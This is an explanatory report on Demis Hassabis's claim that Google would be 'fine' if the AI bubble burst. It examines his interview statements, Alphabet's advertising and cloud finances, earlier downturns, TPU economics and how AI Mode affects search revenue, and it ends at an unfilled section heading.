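# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 claim that Google would be fine if the AI bubble burst

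## What did Hassabis say, and what would it mean for Google to be "fine"?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In January 2026, as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI division, he gave an interview to the Financial Times at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He called parts of the investment in AI "bubble-like", but also called AI probably the most transformative technology ever invented. He said of Google, "If the bubble bursts we will be fine." He reasoned that Google already has a strong business and can add AI to it.

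A bubble is a rise in asset prices or investment well beyond what later earnings justify. It bursts when those prices take a large and lasting fall and new funding drops sharply at the same time, so a fall in share prices alone is not a burst. Because only later earnings can show whether there was a bubble, people can disagree about one for years while it lasts. Hassabis's claim is conditional, so it could be true even if no bubble exists. Testing it means asking what a burst would do to Google, and the relevant accounts and shares are those of its parent company, Alphabet.

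Hassabis has since changed jobs. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced a reorganisation of the AI division in a message he published with Hassabis (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis handed over "day-to-day operational responsibilities" (announcement quoted in 9to5Google, 2026, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*) and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, took over the daily running of the laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

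Both of his jobs give him an interest in the claim. Google's profits pay for his laboratory, and the start-ups whose funding he criticised compete with it for researchers and customers. His confidence alone is therefore little evidence for the claim, though his interest in it is no reason to think him wrong, and he knows the company far better than most commentators do.

### The interview and the argument at Davos

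Hassabis's complaint, as Heikkilä, Morris and Khalaf reported it in the Financial Times, was limited to start-ups that raise billions of dollars in a seed round without having a product. A seed round is a company's first sale of shares to outside investors, and it normally raises a few million dollars to build a prototype. The newspaper, not Hassabis, gave the example of Thinking Machines, the AI laboratory founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis Thinks Ads in Chatbots Are a Bad Idea* (2026), an account of another interview he gave that week, also cites the company as a sign of how fragile such ventures are, because a laboratory with no product has only its staff, who can leave.

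How easily Google would survive a burst depends on which part of the AI industry is the bubble. If it is only the seed rounds, a burst would wipe out some young companies and their investors but hardly affect Google. Google would be more exposed if the bubble is in data centre construction, because it is one of the builders. In the Stellar Moments summary, Hassabis is less certain about data centres than about seed rounds, and grants that the sums are "enormous".

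According to *AI Davos* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the main debate of the week was whether there was a bubble at all. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said there was none. He called the spending "the largest infrastructure buildout in human history" and proposed testing for a bubble by checking what it costs to rent an Nvidia chip (Lichtenberg and Nolan, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI bubble fears are dwarfed*). He said rents were rising even for chips two generations old, and he took this as a sign that established firms such as the drug maker Eli Lilly were moving research budgets into AI. Rising rents show that customers want the chips today, but they are weaker evidence that those customers will earn enough to keep paying, since start-ups funded by investors rent chips too. Huang also has a financial interest in the question because his company sells the chips.

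Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that for AI not to be a bubble, its benefits would have to be "much more evenly spread" (The Irish Times, *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that a "telltale sign" of a bubble would be "if all we are talking about are the tech firms". He expected AI to pass that test. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, was the bluntest of those Kantrowitz quoted. He said "It probably is a bubble" and predicted a correction within a few years.

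### Fuller versions of the claim

Hassabis gave much the same answer in at least five other interviews between November 2025 and January 2026, and most of them include more of his reasoning than the single sentence in the Financial Times.

The earliest was on the podcast Hard Fork, in the week Google released its Gemini 3 model. "Our job is to be winning in both cases, right?" he said, as quoted in New Atlas' *'AI industry is in a bubble' warns Google DeepMind co-founder* (2025). He thought that if the boom continued, Google would have perhaps half a dozen to a dozen new lines of business, in areas such as robotics and drug discovery, each of which might in time be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the industry retrenched, he thought Google would be "best-placed to take advantage". He also expected AI features in products that already have billions of users to bring in revenue in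 the near term.

Hassabis explained his view most fully in December 2025, to the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast. "If there's a retrenchment, fine," he said, according to the transcript on the site Versolexis, and he gave two reasons. The first was Google's "own stack with TPUs", or Tensor Processing Units, which are AI chips that Google designs for itself and also supplies to customers. The second was "all these incredible Google products and the profits they make", to which Google could add its AI. He named Search, where the Gemini model already writes summaries called AI Overviews, and then Workspace, email, YouTube and the Chrome browser. He thought new products such as a universal assistant would be very valuable in time, "but we don't have to rely on that".

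The profits are the more important addition, because they explain how a burst could ruin some AI companies and spare Google. When a bubble bursts, new funding becomes hard to get, and a start-up that spends more than it earns can run out of money within months. A company that pays for research out of its own earnings doesn't need that funding.

Google's chips are a more doubtful advantage. Designing its own should let Google run AI at lower cost than a rival that pays Nvidia's prices, which would help a lot when money is short. But if demand fell, a company that rents its computing power could stop renting, while Google, which owns much of its own, would be left with idle machines.

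Hassabis said "I don't really worry about bubbles" on a CNBC podcast in mid-January, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). He did expect trouble for others, and on the same programme he called "a reckoning" after overexuberance "almost inevitable" and cited the dot-com years as a precedent, according to GMX's *DeepMind CEO admits AI ‘might be in a bubble’*. If the Stellar Moments summary is right, he told the journalist Alex Heath at Davos that AI is a "natural fit" for Google's cash-generating businesses, in a conversation Heath published as *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*. He told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that his job was to make sure that "we win either way".

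These phrases differ in strength. "Fine" describes Google's own condition, while "win" and "best-placed" compare Google with its rivals. A company can win in that sense while losing a great deal of money, as long as its rivals lose more or disappear. Evidence that a burst would hurt OpenAI more than Google therefore supports "we win either way" but doesn't show that Google would be fine.

### Does "we" include other large companies?

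In the Financial Times, Hassabis used "we" to mean Google. He came closest to a wider claim with Kantrowitz, when he contrasted start-ups that have no product with "businesses like us", which have "massive underlying businesses and products". That phrase could include Microsoft or Meta, but the products he had listed earlier in the same answer were Google's own, including its inbox and search, and he ended by saying how well placed Alphabet was. He was cautious when he spoke to Fry about large technology companies as a group, saying there was "a lot of real business underlying" their valuations, "But it remains to be seen."

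Others broadened the claim. ITPro, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of...*, reported that he was less worried about big technology providers, and quoted his words about real business without the caveat that followed them. On the CNBC podcast, the hosts added Microsoft and Meta to the list of companies rich enough to absorb losses on AI. UnHerd (2026) went furthest. In an article published days after the interview, Gavin Haynes wrote that Hassabis's worries did not apply to "the big players", and quoted him as saying that "Google has deep enough pockets to ride this one out". No such sentence appears in the Financial Times interview. Haynes used the quotation to support his own forecast, which may prove right, that Google could be "the last man standing", with OpenAI and Anthropic going the way of the search engines that Google once displaced.

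### The argument step by step

Put together from these interviews, the reasoning runs in five steps, and each holds only under a condition that Hassabis mostly left unspoken.

1. Google's existing business is strong. For the argument to work, the strength has to come from customers who would still be there after a burst. Google also sells computing power to AI companies, and that income would shrink along with the companies that pay it.
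2. The business would hold up in a burst. This requires the damage to stay largely inside the AI industry. If a crash brings on a recession, firms of every kind cut their advertising, and advertising is Google's main source of revenue. New Atlas cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash on the dot-com scale would destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth.
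3. Google can add AI to the business. Here AI must strengthen the old products and not replace them. Hassabis himself has described the risk: "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said of Google in an interview reported by Fortune (2026), which called search the business at stake.
4. Adding AI raises productivity. The gain has to reach Google in the form of higher revenue or lower costs.
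5. So Google would be fine. This follows only if what Google earns in a burst covers what it has already promised to spend.

Hassabis treated the second step as obvious. He told Fry that Google's products make profits, but did not explain why they would stay profitable in a slump.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AI would increase "the efficiency or the productivity of using those products", which benefits users but not necessarily Google. One of his examples was an AI inbox that would take over the chore of sorting email, his "number one pain point". Somebody who clears an inbox in ten minutes instead of forty saves half an hour, but Google earns nothing from this unless the person pays for a subscription, stays with Google instead of leaving for a competitor, or does something else that advertisers will pay for. All three are plausible but not guaranteed, and Google has to pay for the computing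 power behind every AI answer.

The argument's largest omission is Google's spending. Every step before the conclusion is about what Google owns and earns, not what it owes. Kantrowitz put almost exactly this problem to Hassabis, as a collapse in three stages. First, training ever larger models stops yielding much improvement. Then small, cheap models such as Google's own Gemini Flash become good enough for most uses. Finally, the industry's "massive infrastructure commitments" turn out to be useless. Hassabis called this "a plausible, possible scenario" but not the likely one. He argued that AI has already proved itself, above all in science, and that product makers have barely begun to exploit what current models can do. Those are good reasons to expect people to keep using AI, but they don't address the scenario Kantrowitz described, in which people use plenty of AI and need far fewer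 data centres to run it.

### Four things "fine" could mean

Nobody in these interviews asked Hassabis what he meant by "fine". The word could mean that Google stays solvent, stays profitable, or can keep funding AI research, or that its shareholders recover their losses. After a burst, some of these could easily be true without the others.

A company is solvent if it can pay what it owes when the payment falls due. Ordinary debt is only part of what it owes. A purchase commitment is a signed obligation to buy goods or services in future, such as chips, electricity or data-centre space, and most of it does not yet appear as debt in the accounts. A backstop is a promise to pay another company's obligations if that company cannot. It costs nothing while the other company is healthy, but the guarantor has to pay in the same crash that cuts its own income.

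Profit, which is a year's revenue minus that year's expenses, can be misleading in a boom. If a company holds shares in a start-up whose valuation rises, it may record a paper gain, which is an increase in the value of a holding it has not sold. The gain adds to reported profit but brings in no cash, and it turns into a paper loss if the bubble bursts. The revenue backlog can be misleading too. It counts sales that customers have contracted for but that the company has not yet delivered or booked as revenue, and those customers may turn out to be unable to pay.

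Funding research takes cash, so the relevant figures are those for cash flow. Operating cash flow is the cash a company generates by running its business. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, and a company can use it to repay debt, buy other firms, pay its shareholders or build up a reserve.

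Suppose a company has operating cash flow of $100 billion and spends $70 billion on capex, leaving free cash flow of $30 billion. A bust then cuts operating cash flow by a fifth, to $80 billion. If contracts hold the company to its building plans, free cash flow falls by two thirds, to $10 billion. If the company can halve its capex to $35 billion, free cash flow rises to $45 billion, more than before the bust. Google's free cash flow in a bust would therefore depend heavily on how quickly it could stop building.

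Cutting capex would help profit less than it would help cash flow. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected life and deduct a share from profit each year, a charge known as depreciation. If the $70 billion in the example went on equipment with a life of five years, depreciation would reduce profit by $14 billion a year for five years, even if the company bought no more equipment. A company that stopped building when the crash came would therefore save cash immediately but still report poor profits for some time.

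Google could remain solvent, profitable and busy with research while its shareholders lost money, because their returns depend on the share price, which can diverge from the performance of the business for years. Investors call a fall of at least 10% from a recent high a correction and one of at least 20% a bear market; AI shares went through sharp falls of this sort between July and November 2026. A share that has lost 50% must then gain 100% to return to its earlier price. Returns also depend on when an investor bought. The BBC reported in November 2025 that Alphabet's shares had doubled in seven months, taking the company's value to $3.5 trillion, and by the week of Davos it had passed $4 trillion. If the shares halved from there, someone who bought before they doubled would have roughly what they started with, while someone who bought at the $4 trillion valuation would lose half their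 investment.

Hassabis was most likely talking about the company, not its share price. He cited profits and chips to Fry, and both affect whether Google can continue its work. According to Stellar Moments, the CNBC interview dwelt on Google's ability to fund long-range research that need not pay for itself soon. He had told Fry that what would happen to valuations remained to be seen, so a shareholder would be wrong to take "we will be fine" as a promise about Alphabet's stock.

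### "No company is going to be immune"

Two months before Davos, Pichai gave an interview that seems to conflict with Hassabis's claim. Asked what a burst would do to Google, he said, "I think no company is going to be immune, including us" (BBC, *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*). He saw "elements of irrationality" in the boom and said the industry could "overshoot", as it had with the internet. ITPro compared Pichai's remark with what Hassabis told Fry and judged that the two conflicted.

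Pichai's and Hassabis's statements conflict less than the headlines suggest. An immune company would suffer no effect at all, but one that is hurt and recovers may well be fine. In the same interview, Pichai also said that Google could weather the storm because it owns its "full stack" of technology, from chips to models to the data on YouTube. Hassabis gave similar reasons a few weeks later. ITPro acknowledged the overlap at the end of its article, describing a shared "party line" that Google is well placed.

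Whether Hassabis and Pichai still conflict depends on what "fine" means. Pichai's warning is compatible with Google staying solvent, and even staying profitable on lower earnings. It is harder to reconcile with Google maintaining its research funding, because a company that has been badly hurt usually looks for things to cut, and neither man said what Google would cut. The two would plainly contradict each other if Hassabis had meant that a burst bubble wouldn't hurt investors through the share price, but his remark to Fry about valuations suggests that he and Pichai agreed on this point.

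## How much does Google's established business earn, and would it hold up in a downturn?

Alphabet made $129.0 billion of operating income in 2025 on revenue of $402.8 billion, and most of that profit came from advertising. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and investment gains. It is a better guide for judging Hassabis's claim than net income, which also includes paper gains and losses on Alphabet's shareholdings. In the third quarter of 2026, operating income rose 30% from a year earlier while net income fell 24%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a swing from investment gains to losses.

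### Where the money comes from

Alphabet reports its results in three segments. Google Services includes Search, YouTube, Maps, Android and Chrome, along with subscriptions, app sales and phones. Google Cloud rents computing power to businesses and sells them software such as Workspace. Other Bets includes the ventures outside Google, such as the driverless-car company Waymo. Alphabet doesn't count the cost of shared AI research, including developing the Gemini models, in any of the three segments.

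| $ billion | Revenue, 2025 | Operating income, 2025 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Operating income, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 342.7 | 139.4 | 96.3 | 39.2 |
| Google Cloud | 58.7 | 13.9 | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| Other Bets, shared AI research and other items | 1.4 | −24.3 | 0.6 | −9.7 |
| Alphabet total | 402.8 | 129.0 | 127.6 | 40.6 |

The 2025 figures come from *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Alphabet's annual report. The 2026 figures are the company's results as reported by Keys (2026) in *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3*. The third row is the total minus the two Google segments.

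Google Services kept about 41 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating income in both periods. Cloud's margin is catching up fast, rising from 24% in 2025 to 36.2% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

Shared AI research and other company-level costs were $16.8 billion in 2025, and Google Services earned more than eight times that. On these figures, Google could keep paying its researchers through a very bad year for advertising. But the $16.8 billion excludes most of the spending on new data centres, because Google deducts capital expenditure from profit only gradually, as depreciation.

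Most of the recent growth has come from Cloud, which is less established than Google Services. Alphabet's total revenue rose by $25.2 billion from the $102.3 billion it reported for the third quarter of 2025, and Cloud accounted for $15.6 billion of the increase. Operating income rose by $7.5 billion at Cloud and $5.6 billion at Google Services.

That $5.6 billion increase overstates the older business's growth, because Google had booked a $3.5 billion European fine in the 2025 quarter. Without the fine, the operating income of Google Services would have grown by about 6%, not 17%. The quarter's profit was slightly below the $40.1 billion the segment earned in the last three months of 2025, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2026), though those months include the Christmas shopping season. So the business Hassabis relies on is very large and profitable but no longer growing quickly. A rising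 share of Alphabet's profit comes from selling computing power, partly to AI companies that a burst would hurt.

### How much of the profit is advertising?

Advertising brought in $294.7 billion in 2025, or 73% of Alphabet's revenue. Search and Google's other properties earned $224.5 billion, and YouTube earned $40.4 billion. The remaining $29.8 billion came from Google Network, which places ads on other companies' websites and apps and passes most of the money on to those companies. By the third quarter of 2026, advertising's share of revenue had fallen to 64% because Cloud had grown much faster.

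Alphabet does not report advertising profit separately, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Advertising made up 86% of Google Services' revenue in 2025. If it earned the same margin as the rest of the segment, it produced about $120 billion of operating income, or 93% of Alphabet's total after losses elsewhere in the company. The true figure is probably higher, because Alphabet states that margins on its other revenue are generally lower than on advertising. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2026 gives about $33 billion, or 82% of the total.

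When advertising revenue falls, some costs fall with it. The main one is traffic acquisition cost, which is what Google pays the sites that carry its advertisements and the companies that send it searches, such as phone makers and browser developers. It was equal to 20.3% of advertising revenue in 2025. Many other costs don't fall with revenue. Alphabet describes the cost of running its data centres as "generally less variable in nature", and quarterly depreciation on its property and equipment had risen 49% in a year to $8.4 billion by September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

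If advertising revenue fell 10% from its 2025 level and Google saved only on traffic acquisition costs, revenue would drop by $29.5 billion and operating income by about $23.5 billion, or 18%. A 20% fall would reduce operating income by 36%, leaving more than $80 billion. Advertising revenue would have to fall by about 55% to wipe out all of the 2025 operating income. This is a rough estimate of how much lost advertising revenue Google could absorb, because the company would also cut other costs and its Cloud profits might shrink at the same time.

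### Advertising in three downturns

Nothing close to a 55% fall has happened since Google listed its shares in 2004. Google's revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, kept growing year over year through the financial crisis of 2008–09, which brought the longest recession in that period. In the first quarter of 2009, revenue was $5.51 billion, up 6% from a year earlier but down 3% from the previous quarter (Google, 2009). That was the first quarter-to-quarter decline since the listing, according to Silicon UK's *Google Revenues Hit by Downturn*, which quoted Eric Schmidt, then chief executive: "Google is absolutely feeling the impact." A year earlier, revenue had been growing at 42%.

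Profit held up better than Schmidt's remark suggests. Net income rose from $1.31 billion to $1.42 billion over the same year, according to Chief Marketer's *Site Revenue Up, AdSense Revenue Off For Google*. By the third quarter, revenue was up 7% from a year earlier, and Schmidt said the worst of the recession was over (Google, 2009). Operating income in the first quarter of 2010 was $2.49 billion, up 32% from $1.88 billion a year earlier. Google also protected its cash by cutting capital expenditure by about two thirds in 2009.

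The 2009 record is less reassuring than it looks because Google was then a young company taking business from newspapers and other older media. Schmidt credited the result partly to users and advertisers moving online. A recession can speed up that move, since firms with less to spend may favour advertisements whose results they can measure. Most of that shift is now over, and Google is so large that it can't easily escape a general fall in advertising.

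The early months of the Covid-19 pandemic hit harder. In the second quarter of 2020 Google's advertising revenue fell 8% from a year earlier, to $29.9 billion, and Alphabet's total revenue fell 2%, its first decline ever. Search revenue fell most, by about 10%, partly because travel companies had little to sell. Operating income fell 30%, to $6.4 billion. That drop was about as large in dollars as the drop in advertising revenue, as one would expect when a company's costs are mostly fixed or still rising. By the third quarter advertising revenue was growing again, up 10% from a year earlier. But governments and central banks had given households and firms enormous support, which they might not do after an AI crash.

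The downturn of 2022–23 was milder but resembles an AI burst more closely. Technology shares fell sharply, with the Nasdaq Composite down by a third in 2022, and venture capital became scarce, but the United States avoided a deep recession. In the third quarter of 2022, Google's advertising revenue still rose 2.5% from a year earlier, from $53.13 billion to $54.48 billion, while YouTube's fell, according to RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 results miss Street view as YouTube ad revenues drop*. Alphabet's net income fell 27%. Advertising revenue then fell by nearly 4% in the fourth quarter and was flat in the first quarter of 2023, but grew 6% over the full year. Operating income fell 5% in 2022 and rose 13% in 2023, a year that began with Google cutting about 12,000 jobs.

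Google stayed profitable through all three downturns, and its advertising revenue was growing again within a year of each low point. That is good evidence for the second step of Hassabis's argument, which he treated as obvious. It is weaker evidence that Google would hold up in a long slump, because none of the three downturns kept advertising down for more than a few quarters.

### How a crash would reach Google's advertisers

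A fall in AI shares would affect Google's advertising income in two ways. The more direct is that AI start-ups, which spend investors' money on advertisements to attract users, would stop buying them when the money ran out. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2022, when Google's executives named cryptocurrency firms among the advertisers that were cutting back.

Alphabet does not break down advertising revenue by type of customer, so outsiders can't measure the share that comes from AI companies or venture-funded firms. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that OpenAI, one very large buyer, spent about $2 billion on sales and advertising in the first half of that year. If OpenAI had kept up that pace all year and spent all the money on Google ads, which it certainly did not, the total would have been 1.4% of Google's advertising revenue. Even if AI and venture-funded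 firms together bought a tenth of Google's advertisements, a deliberately high guess, and then halved their budgets, Google would lose 5% of its advertising revenue and about 9% of its 2025 operating income.

Google's indirect losses, through a weaker economy, could be far larger. Households that own shares feel poorer after a crash and spend less. Lenders become cautious, companies delay hiring, and even firms that have never bought an AI product sell less. Gopinath's $20 trillion estimate of lost household wealth matters to Google mainly because of these effects.

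Weaker sales at advertisers quickly affect Google's revenue because of how it sells search advertising. Advertisers bid in an auction and pay when somebody clicks. If a shop makes $100 of profit on each sale and sells to one in every 50 people who click, a click is worth $2 to it, and it won't knowingly bid more. If shoppers become hesitant and only one in 60 buys, a click is worth $1.67. The shop then lowers its bid or leaves the auction, which it can do quickly because it has no long contract committing it to a budget.

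Search revenue is roughly the number of clicks multiplied by the average price per click, and a recession can lower both. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks rose 8% and the price per click 4% in the third quarter of 2026. Together, these increases produce the 12% growth in Search revenue that Alphabet reported for the quarter. If clicks instead fell by 5% and the price by 10%, revenue would drop by 14.5%, worse than in the pandemic quarter.

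The auction also gives Google some protection. An advertiser that can trace sales to particular clicks has a reason to keep paying for the profitable ones, whereas a general brand campaign is easier to cancel. This may help explain why YouTube's advertising revenue shrank in late 2022 while Search was still growing. When some bidders drop out, others can buy the clicks at a lower price, which softens the fall in revenue. Google would enter a downturn with Search revenue already growing more slowly than the 19% rate at the start of 2026.

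### Antitrust rulings

Courts and regulators could reduce the same income whether or not AI shares fall. In 2024 an American federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies, issued in September 2025, banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep Chrome and go on paying for prominent placement. Another federal judge ruled against Google's advertising technology business in 2025, and the Justice Department asked for a partial break-up. That case threatens relatively little profit because it mostly concerns the Network business, which brought in only 6% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and passes most of it to partners. In Europe, Google paid a $5.2 billion fine over Android and took a $1.0 billion charge for two more fines, Rijo reported. A segment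 that earns $39 billion in a quarter can afford fines of that size. A lasting loss of searches to competitors would do more harm, and the data-sharing order could contribute to it.

### Rivals without such a business

OpenAI is the clearest contrast with Google because it depends on investors to keep operating. The Information reported that it took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $2.5 billion more cash than it brought in. Investors covered the difference, and earlier that year they had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in a single funding round. If they stopped funding it, OpenAI would have no older business to fall back on, so it would have to raise its prices or cut the computing power its products depend on.

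CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, relies on lenders. Its 2025 share prospectus reports 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion and a net loss of $863 million. The company made an operating profit of $324 million, but interest on its borrowing came to $361 million. Microsoft provided 62% of the revenue, so losing that one customer could have put CoreWeave out of business.

Oracle doesn't quite belong in this group. It has an established, profitable database software business, and in the year to May 2025 it earned $12.4 billion in net income on revenue of $57.4 billion. But its revenue was only a seventh of Alphabet's, and its capital expenditure of $21.2 billion already exceeded its operating cash flow. It then took on far larger obligations to build data centres, above all for OpenAI, and borrowed to pay for them. A company's safety therefore depends on the size of its commitments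 as well as the strength of its older business.

These figures are from 2024 and 2025, too old to show how each company would fare in a burst today, but they clearly show that the two get their money from different sources. Google earns more in a few weeks than OpenAI took in over those six months. Google has also begun to use outside money. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter of 2026, when its capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations. But it needs that money to expand, whereas OpenAI in 2025 needed outside money to cover its existing costs, so a funding shortage would hurt OpenAI sooner.

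### What Google's own chips change

Hassabis's other reason for confidence was the TPU, Google's own AI chip, which saves money mainly by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so customers paid roughly four times what its products cost to make. Google still pays Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, and TSMC, which manufactures it, but avoids much of Nvidia's mark-up.

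SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in November 2025 that Google's latest TPU cost Google about 44% less per chip to own and run than a comparable Nvidia system. It put the saving at about 30% for outside customers, whose price includes Google's profit. The saving on real work depends on how well the software uses each chip, but a gap close to that size would still let Google offer AI answers at prices that would lose money for a competitor.

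Designing its own chips also gives Google a supply that Nvidia doesn't control, which is valuable while every AI company wants more chips than it can get. But Google is only partly independent of Nvidia. The two compete for TSMC's factories and the same scarce memory, and Alphabet says its data centres run on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, as well as its own TPUs.

If the bubble burst, both advantages would probably shrink. Chips would no longer be scarce, and Nvidia could cut its prices a lot without selling at a loss. Equipment from failed companies would also sell cheaply. Google would keep its lower running costs, but its rivals could buy or rent computing power for much less than Google had paid to build its own.

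Google now also needs to sell TPUs. Rijo reported that Alphabet called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth" at Cloud in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion over the first nine months of the year. The company did not explain the increase, but chips awaiting delivery are a likely cause. If buyers disappeared, Google could use some of the unsold machines in its own data centres. Writing off the entire inventory would cost about a third of one quarter's operating income.

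## Does adding AI to Google's products raise revenue or productivity?

Hassabis told the Financial Times that Google could add AI features to its business and get "more productivity" out of it. He may have meant that Google's products would earn more, because people would use them more or advertisers would pay more. He may also have meant that Google's staff would get more done, because AI would take over part of their work. The two claims need separate evidence, since a company's engineers can work faster without its products earning more.

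### How AI answers change a search

An ordinary Google search returns a list of links with some advertisements around them. On many searches, AI Overviews, the summaries written by Gemini, appear above the links without the user asking for them. In AI Mode, Google writes a detailed answer using information from several websites, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as those in traditional search, according to *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

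Google opened AI Mode to all American users in May 2025 and to most of the world that October. By July 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, Pichai said on Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call (Alphabet, 2026), and Google had merged it with AI Overviews into a single search experience. Not all of those users sought it out. Rijo (2026) points out in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that Google has no setting to turn off either feature, although a "Web" filter still gives plain links.

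AI Mode had no ads outside the United States until late October 2026, when Google began showing labelled ads beside its answers in ten more countries (Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). These include India, Canada and Australia, and Google planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of the year (full list in Schwartz (2026), *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). American users now also see ads after their follow-up questions. Google enters advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns into AI Mode and doesn't let them opt out (Rijo (2026), in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*). Two weeks after the expansion, a single AI Mode answer for a shopper carried four sponsored placements (Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*).

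An AI answer could make an advertisement worth more or less. Someone who tells Google that they have flat feet, train on gravel and want to spend under $120 gives a shoe shop much more useful information than someone who just types "running shoes". But a good answer may also leave the person with no reason to click on anything.

### Search revenue and clicks in 2026

Search revenue was growing at 17% a year when Hassabis spoke at Davos, Pichai said in *Q4 earnings call*. Growth was 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Alphabet's shares fell sharply after the third-quarter results, partly because investors were already worried that AI answers would take revenue from the older business. The fund manager David Wagner said that investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating" (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock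 sinks in early after-hours trading*).

The slowdown is real, but smaller than it appears from the quarterly percentages. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on a call that exchange rates added about three percentage points to the company's total growth in the first quarter, and that she expected them to add only one point in the second (Alphabet, 2026). Search's first-quarter growth also looked higher because Search had grown more slowly in early 2025 than later that year. Comparing revenue with two years earlier removes most of that effect. On that basis, Search revenue was up 31% in the first quarter of 2026 and 28% in the third.

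Search revenue was flat from the second quarter to the third, however, at $63.3 billion in both. In 2025, it grew by about 4% between the same two quarters.

Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, gave investors three reasons for the slower growth, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026): AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search, currencies had moved, and advertisers had changed their spending. Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with the 11% that Rijo reported for the first nine months, while the average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. Clicks must therefore have grown by 12% or 13% in the first half of the year, and nearly all of the slowdown came from clicks. Exchange rates can't explain that, because they affect the dollar price of a click, not the number of clicks. Lower earnings in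 AI Mode or smaller advertising budgets could explain it, but the figures don't show which. The click count is also slightly imprecise as a measure of search, because Alphabet includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Maps and its app shop.

### Why queries can grow faster than revenue

While click growth slowed, the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, according to Pichai, who did not give the rate. Paid clicks rose 8%, so if searches grew by more than that, the average search produced fewer paid clicks than a year before. If searches grew by 15%, for example, paid clicks per search fell by about 6% and revenue per search by 2% to 3%.

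This is unsurprising because most searches have never earned Google anything. On the first-quarter call, the JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth put the share of queries that carry ads at about 20%, and Schindler replied that he saw "upside in that coverage number". Someone asking why the sky is blue isn't about to buy anything, and a tool that answers questions well will attract more queries like that. Schindler describes many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", the advertising term for people who have not decided what to buy. Until October, AI Mode also had no ads in most countries, so part of the gap in earnings came from Google's own timetable for introducing them and should close as the ads spread.

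AI Mode queries that earn little still add to Google's revenue if people make them on top of their ordinary searches, but they reduce it if they replace searches that would have earned more. Suppose Google handles 100 ordinary searches that earn $1 each on average, and an AI Mode query earns 40 cents. If people add 20 AI Mode queries and keep searching as before, queries rise by 20% and revenue rises by 8%, to $108. If they instead add 40 AI Mode queries and drop 20 ordinary searches, queries still rise by 20%, but revenue falls to $96.

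AI Mode adds to revenue only if what it earns per query, as a fraction of what an ordinary search earns, is larger than the share of its queries that replace ordinary searches. Schindler says "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. If 90% are incremental, AI Mode raises revenue when it earns more than 10% as much per query as ordinary search. If 55% are, it has to earn more than 45% as much. Google has disclosed neither the exact incremental share nor what AI Mode earns per query. Counting incremental queries is also a generous measure for a conversational product, because a person who asks three follow-up questions about one pair of shoes may add three queries but will still buy one pair.

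Google has some evidence that the new ads work. Schindler told investors that people click on sponsored product listings in AI Mode about as often as on unpaid ones, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. That is encouraging for advertisers, but settling the argument would require comparing these ads with ads in ordinary search.

### Do AI answers reduce clicks?

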